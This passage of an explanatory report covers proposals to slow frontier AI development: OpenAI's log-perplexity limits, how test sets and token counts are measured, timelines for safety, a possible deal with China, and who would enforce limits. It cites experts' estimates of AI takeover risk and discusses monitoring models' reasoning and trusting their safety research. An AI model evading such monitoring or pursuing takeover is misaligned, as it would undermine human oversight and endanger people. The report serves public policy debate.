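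Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses one. His proposed first limit would hold until people can monitor AI better, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not suggest a number or a date for it.

A developer can measure log-perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before a model has learned to use tools or carry out long tasks. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, considers it much better than computing power alone, but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural basis for limits.

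Comparing companies is difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,333, their log-perplexities are 0.76 and 0.57. The second model looks far better but isn't. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

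bits per byte = total loss/(number of bytes × ln 2).

If the file is 4,000 bytes long, both models score about 0.27. Microsoft didn't need this conversion when it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and found the model roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The choice of test data also matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test set as a fixed snapshot of company code. A model trained on more programs could score better without being more capable in other fields. Publishing a test set would let all developers use the same one, but they could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Mowshowitz reports worries that OpenAI's figures may not account for a change in how it divided text after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz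 doubts this but considers it possible because the test set is small.

Log-perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. As a result, a ceiling set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress made over the almost three years to GPT-5.2, a period in which models learned to reason at length. OpenAI's leaders therefore want to combine the measure with other evaluations, but developers then also have to agree on those evaluations.

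It is unclear how closely the measure tracks danger. Mowshowitz notes that log-perplexity and mathematical ability improved together, but almost everything about AI has been improving, so one need not have caused the other. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki adds that as models approach the lowest possible score, wherever that is, smaller gains will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. A series of limits would therefore probably need to get closer together as scores fell.

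The proposal is also vague about enforcement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Embedded evaluators could solve part of the problem by running the test on an agreed secret data set. But the other companies would first have to accept the idea, and developers of open models might not. Anthropic prefers capability tests but hasn't named one to use instead. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may explain why Anthropic hasn't published its own scores, since it went public on 19 November and faces restrictions on what it can say until 14 December.

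### Who wants to slow down, and by how much

Several people who run or advise leading developers now want some kind of limit on speed. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, set out their principles in an OpenAI statement. Pachocki gave his own view in the September essay *An Alien Mind*. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent the method of training models on people's judgements, spoke for himself in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risks (Christiano). Carlsmith also speaks for himself, not for Anthropic.

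The AI Futures Project wants the biggest slowdown. Under its plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is among those who reject slowing down. He said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

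| Who | What they want now | What would allow faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A slower pace, partly set by law, but no pause | Better safety and security |
| Altman and Brockman | Continued progress up to shared limits | Proven safeguards; growth in people's own abilities |
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist | Confidence in alignment and monitoring |
| Christiano | Probably a slowdown, starting now | Security and institutions that make it possible to brake hard later |
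| Carlsmith | A serious effort to make restraint possible | Enough safety progress for the next stage |
| AI Futures Project | A pause in AI research, then a deal with China | High confidence in how to build superintelligence safely |
| Bessent | No pause | — |

### How long safety will take

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, even if AI did much of the safety research. In terms of the waiting rule, he expects each month of work to keep lowering the risk for far longer than Amodei does.

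Amodei's view assumes that careful engineering can handle more capable systems much as it handles present ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes his position as operational excellence plus a moderate amount of caution. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track for one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His assessment makes it harder to believe that one or two extra years would be enough, though he gave no timetable.

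Christiano believes the risk of AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible. He hopes the actual risk is much lower because developers won't take the fastest path, but he still considers it exceptionally high with realistic policies. He stresses that nobody has a model or comparable cases from which to calculate the risk, so his estimate is an expert's judgement. People who start from a much lower estimate will accept less delay.

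Carlsmith argues, without relying on a precise number, that people will fail, however skilled they are, if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Someone who admits that this could happen but opposes any serious restraint has, in effect, no plan for surviving it. This is a strong reason to prepare a way to stop, but a weaker reason to stop now. Carlsmith regards the practical questions as the hard ones.

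### Whether China would join

Bessent and the AI Futures Project both think the United States can't safely stop for many years while China continues. Bessent concludes that it can't pause, and has said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, concludes that the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

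Bessent's argument is strongest against a long pause that only one country observes. It barely applies to short delays, since American companies are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-month wait for each American company would use up only part of that lead. The AI Futures Project's delay until 2040 would have to last through more than a decade of better algorithms, which could make even a small number of hidden chips dangerous, so inspectors would need to restrain research as well as count hardware.

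Carlsmith points out that countries would find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on how to start again. To approve a new model, an international body would have to judge whether it was safe, which might require countries to share algorithms they want to keep secret. He also worries that a badly designed agreement would give authoritarian governments an advantage. Still, he thinks that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments would have leverage because few suppliers make the necessary chips.

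### Whether a slowdown would slow safety work too

Pachocki thinks that safety research has depended heavily on progress in AI itself. For example, researchers could monitor chains of thought only once models had learned to reason in them. A complete stop might therefore make risk fall more slowly each month, which would weaken the case for waiting. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. In his view, defenders have a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems.

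Yet Pachocki also believes that no developer can responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining research as much as AI could allow. He would slow down where necessary and direct more of the automated research towards safety. Anthropic's waiting period similarly lets a new model do safety work first. This works only if a developer can trust the new model's safety research, which is hard before people have studied the model.

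The timing of a slowdown also matters. Christiano would probably slow down now, so that developers and governments are able to slow down later, when it matters most. But a developer that uses up its lead now has less of it later, when it can study more dangerous systems. Carlsmith adds that a pause can create an overhang, a store of unused progress that arrives all at once when the pause ends. If people considered a slowdown pointless, they could also turn against later ones. These are reasons to use an early slowdown for lasting measures, such as security and inspections.

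### Who should control the brake

Under most proposals for slowing down, development would speed up again once AI is safe. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but don't say how society should make that decision. They want the first limit to depend on monitorability. They argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

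Voluntary limits of this kind are hard to rely on. Adler called for slowdowns that are predictable and that others can verify, instead of decisions each company makes as it goes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly calling for rules while paying lobbyists to oppose them, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

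Legal limits raise the question of who would enforce them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

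Some people who don't oppose regulation share the worry about power. Carlsmith thinks that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, especially if they brought AI development under one institution. Amodei would require a well-defined process before the government could block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects huge problems with such a veto, but supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.
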